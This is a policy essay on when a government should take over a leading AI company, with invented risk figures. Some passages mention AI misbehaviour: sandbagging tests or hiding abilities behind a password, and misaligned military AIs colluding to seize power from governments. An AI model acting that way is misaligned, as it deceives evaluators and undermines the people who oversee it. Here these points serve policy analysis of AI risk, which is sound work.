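An opponent could argue that d might be above 0.9. Such a president could arrest the chief executive, and the company would gain nothing from a court ruling that he ignored. Or the company might help him in return for protection from its rivals. In either case, private ownership would do little to protect the public, and neither the company nor the president would be accountable.

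Still, coercing the developer takes time and usually becomes visible. Engineers can resign and describe what the government demanded, and a delay of a few months might last until an election. A president who already owned the model would face none of these obstacles.

Keeping the company private protects against misuse by a national leader only if the leader cannot already give the model orders. It offers no protection if the government has its own copy of the weights or the developer's chief executive is the president's ally. The remaining protection would then come from any refusals the developer had trained into the model and from comparable models held by others.

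Members of Congress and state officials would need a way to recognise this scenario, because opponents of almost every president accuse him of ignoring the law. Defiance of a final judgment is a better sign than hostility towards judges. Trump's response to the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling does not meet that test, because he tried to get round the ruling but did not openly defy it.

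### Leads of weeks

When several companies are only weeks apart, as the leading American developers were at the end of 2026, they should stay separate and follow common rules for testing. The company risk is low because rivals can soon match any advantage. If f were 0.5 per cent and r stayed at 0.5, a takeover would remove only 0.25 percentage points of risk. With d at 0.4, a takeover would be safer only if g were below about 0.4 per cent.

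The main drawback of this arrangement is that it leaves little time for safety work. Ajeya Cotra accepts in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that keeping several companies at the same level conflicts with preventing AI from taking power, because a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. She also thinks keeping the companies level would be hard. Merging them would remove the pressure to race, at least within the country. Barnett and Scher add that having many developers might not spread power very evenly, because AI could still cause great economic inequality and people could still seize power, through extortion for example.

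Common rules can provide some of the missing time. Forethought suggests that a central body approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Such rules might fail because governments have little experience regulating such risks. Forethought lists this possibility among the ways its view against merging the companies could be wrong. If companies repeatedly evaded the tests and the government could not stop them, the case for merging them would be much stronger.

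Officials should also check whether the leading company has unreleased models and whether its research has sharply accelerated. If they find either, they may need to treat the company as if it had a long lead.

### A foreign state close behind

Competition from a hostile state gives the government its best reason to become more involved. The companies would need protection from foreign intelligence services, and the armed forces would need to use the models, so a licensing regulator alone would not be enough. The safer arrangement is a public-private consortium of companies that remain separate. The government would pay for and enforce strict security, and each new use of a model would need the consent of both the government and the company that built it. A president could use the models for defence but could not secretly use them against citizens without a company's agreement.

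People who want a single national project would object that requiring two parties to agree is too slow for a military conflict. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of months could be decisive in one. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes Chinese infrastructure investments worth roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for prices, as a possible first move towards a nationally coordinated programme. It considers Chinese developers genuine contenders even without espionage. It also presents oversight as essential to a national project, but admits that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this".

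Speed matters most for defensive tasks such as repairing software or tracking missiles. The companies could approve those tasks in advance and consider other requests one by one. The Defense Production Act, while in force, also lets the armed forces go ahead of other customers without the government taking over the company.

The comparison must also include the risk from foreign states. In the example where g is 6 per cent, a takeover raises the total domestic risk by 1.6 percentage points, so it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from the foreign state by more than that, say from 10 to 8 per cent. But it might increase the foreign risk instead. Barnett and Scher expect other countries to see a national project as a Manhattan Project for AI, and fear that China would speed up or threaten sabotage. They think lighter government involvement would alarm China less.

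Which arrangement is safer depends partly on how many chips a rival state has. Forethought accepts that if China lacked the computing power to respond, merging American developers could lengthen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race. Repeated thefts from companies that had followed strict government security rules would be another reason to prefer a single project, because they would show that separate companies could not protect their models.

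It may be hard to tell how close the foreign state is. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on tests, or hide some of its abilities behind a password, so officials who relied on published Chinese models might underestimate the danger. A government that wanted more control could also exaggerate the danger. Congress should therefore see the evidence before approving a merger.

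### A leading model whose alignment is in doubt

If there is serious doubt about a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, nobody should use it except to test it. The company and the government should both stop using it for research, weapons or administration, and a regulator should enforce the halt. A government takeover would change who controls the model but would not fix it.

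Stopping only the leader could make matters worse. Its rivals probably use similar training methods, so their models may have the same fault, and a less careful company could move ahead. Cotra fears an even worse outcome, in which misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to take power from both governments, even if their goals differ. The halt should therefore cover every comparable American model, and an agreement with China should extend it to Chinese ones.

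This difficulty is also the best argument for a single project, because its director could stop without falling behind a domestic rival. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, agree that halting American development might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately presents only the worries about centralisation, but it accepts that centralising may be the best available option because it may be hard to keep safety standards high among many developers. However, the leaders of a project that the government had created to beat China might be the least willing to stop, and the government would be judging the safety of its own model.

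Barnett and Scher rate a worldwide halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for lasting authoritarian rule. They admit that a halt would be hard to establish and would delay the benefits of AI, and they think it might take decades to learn enough to resume safely. Their support for it depends on their view that loss of control is the likely outcome. Those at Forethought who oppose merging put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which is one reason they give more weight to the concentration of power. If Barnett and Scher are right, whether a company or a president controls such a system matters much less than whether anyone builds it.

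An international project might be the safest way to resume the work, because no single president would command it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively calls such a project the best feasible way to manage the transition to AI far more capable than people. It also warns that such a project could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development.

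The government should take custody of the weights and computers only if the company refuses an order to stop, or if inspectors cannot confirm that it has stopped. The law should forbid the president to run the model during that time. Otherwise, an official could use doubts about its safety as a pretext for acquiring it. The halt could end once independent testers had good evidence that the fault was gone.

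### Acting early or late

Presidential inaugurations come every four years, so a one-year lead that starts at a random time has a one in four chance of including one. The next inauguration is in January 2029, so if a one-year lead began in 2027, the same president would be in office throughout the emergency. But any institution that lasts at least four years will continue into another presidential term, so officials cannot judge a permanent takeover by the character of the president who carries it out.

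Many people argued in late 2026 that the government had little time left to deal with AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said it could not wait until 2027. They were calling for limits on AI, not government control of it, so Hinton's warning supports immediate work on inspections and a legal power to stop development more than it supports a state project.

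Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes two possibilities. If AI research accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. Alternatively, progress might meet bottlenecks, competitors might soon catch up, and existing governments might cope without much trouble. In the first case, a government that waited to take over the leading company might find it already too strong to control. In the second, an early takeover could leave the government with dangerous powers and no emergency to justify them.

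The rule can show why early and late takeovers both perform badly. The table again uses invented values, with g still at 3 per cent and d still at 0.4.

| When the government takes over | f | r | Company risk removed | Leader risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with weak evidence of a dangerous lead | 1% | 0.3 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| After inspectors confirm the lead | 4% | 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
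| Late, when the company is already dominant | 20% | 0.95 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

Early on, the government could easily take control, but the company would probably never have become dangerous anyway. By the late stage, the danger is obvious, but the company can keep most of its power despite a takeover. In this example, a takeover is worthwhile only between those stages. If research were running at ten times its old pace, that period might last only weeks, less time than Congress normally needs to pass a law.

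Preparation can therefore begin long before a takeover. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but think it could be especially useful to plan how one would absorb other developers, because the eventual decision may be rushed and chaotic. Forethought denies that a merger is inevitable, but agrees that if one is coming, people should start working towards a good version soon. It suggests limiting such a project to the first stage of training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

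Herd makes a stronger argument for early control. He thinks that if governments are bound to take control of AGI, it may be best for them to do so while they can still limit its spread. This is a good reason to secure model weights early, since stolen weights can't be recalled. It is a weaker reason to let a president give the model orders early, because Congress could grant that power later if necessary.

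Some measures, such as inspections, are worthwhile even when the evidence is weak. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that automated research could speed up progress with little warning while most of the best information stays inside the companies. Inspectors would give the government more of that information. If the early risk from the company were 1 per cent and inspections removed only a tenth of it, they would be worthwhile as long as they added less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of misuse by a national leader. They would probably add less than that, provided that the inspectors could not run the model for the government and reported to both parties in Congress.

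A government that has waited too long to take control of a company may still be able to cut off the company's electricity, which requires less knowledge and cooperation than running its model. To keep that option usable, officials should arrange a fallback for hospitals and the armed forces while the company's lead is still small.
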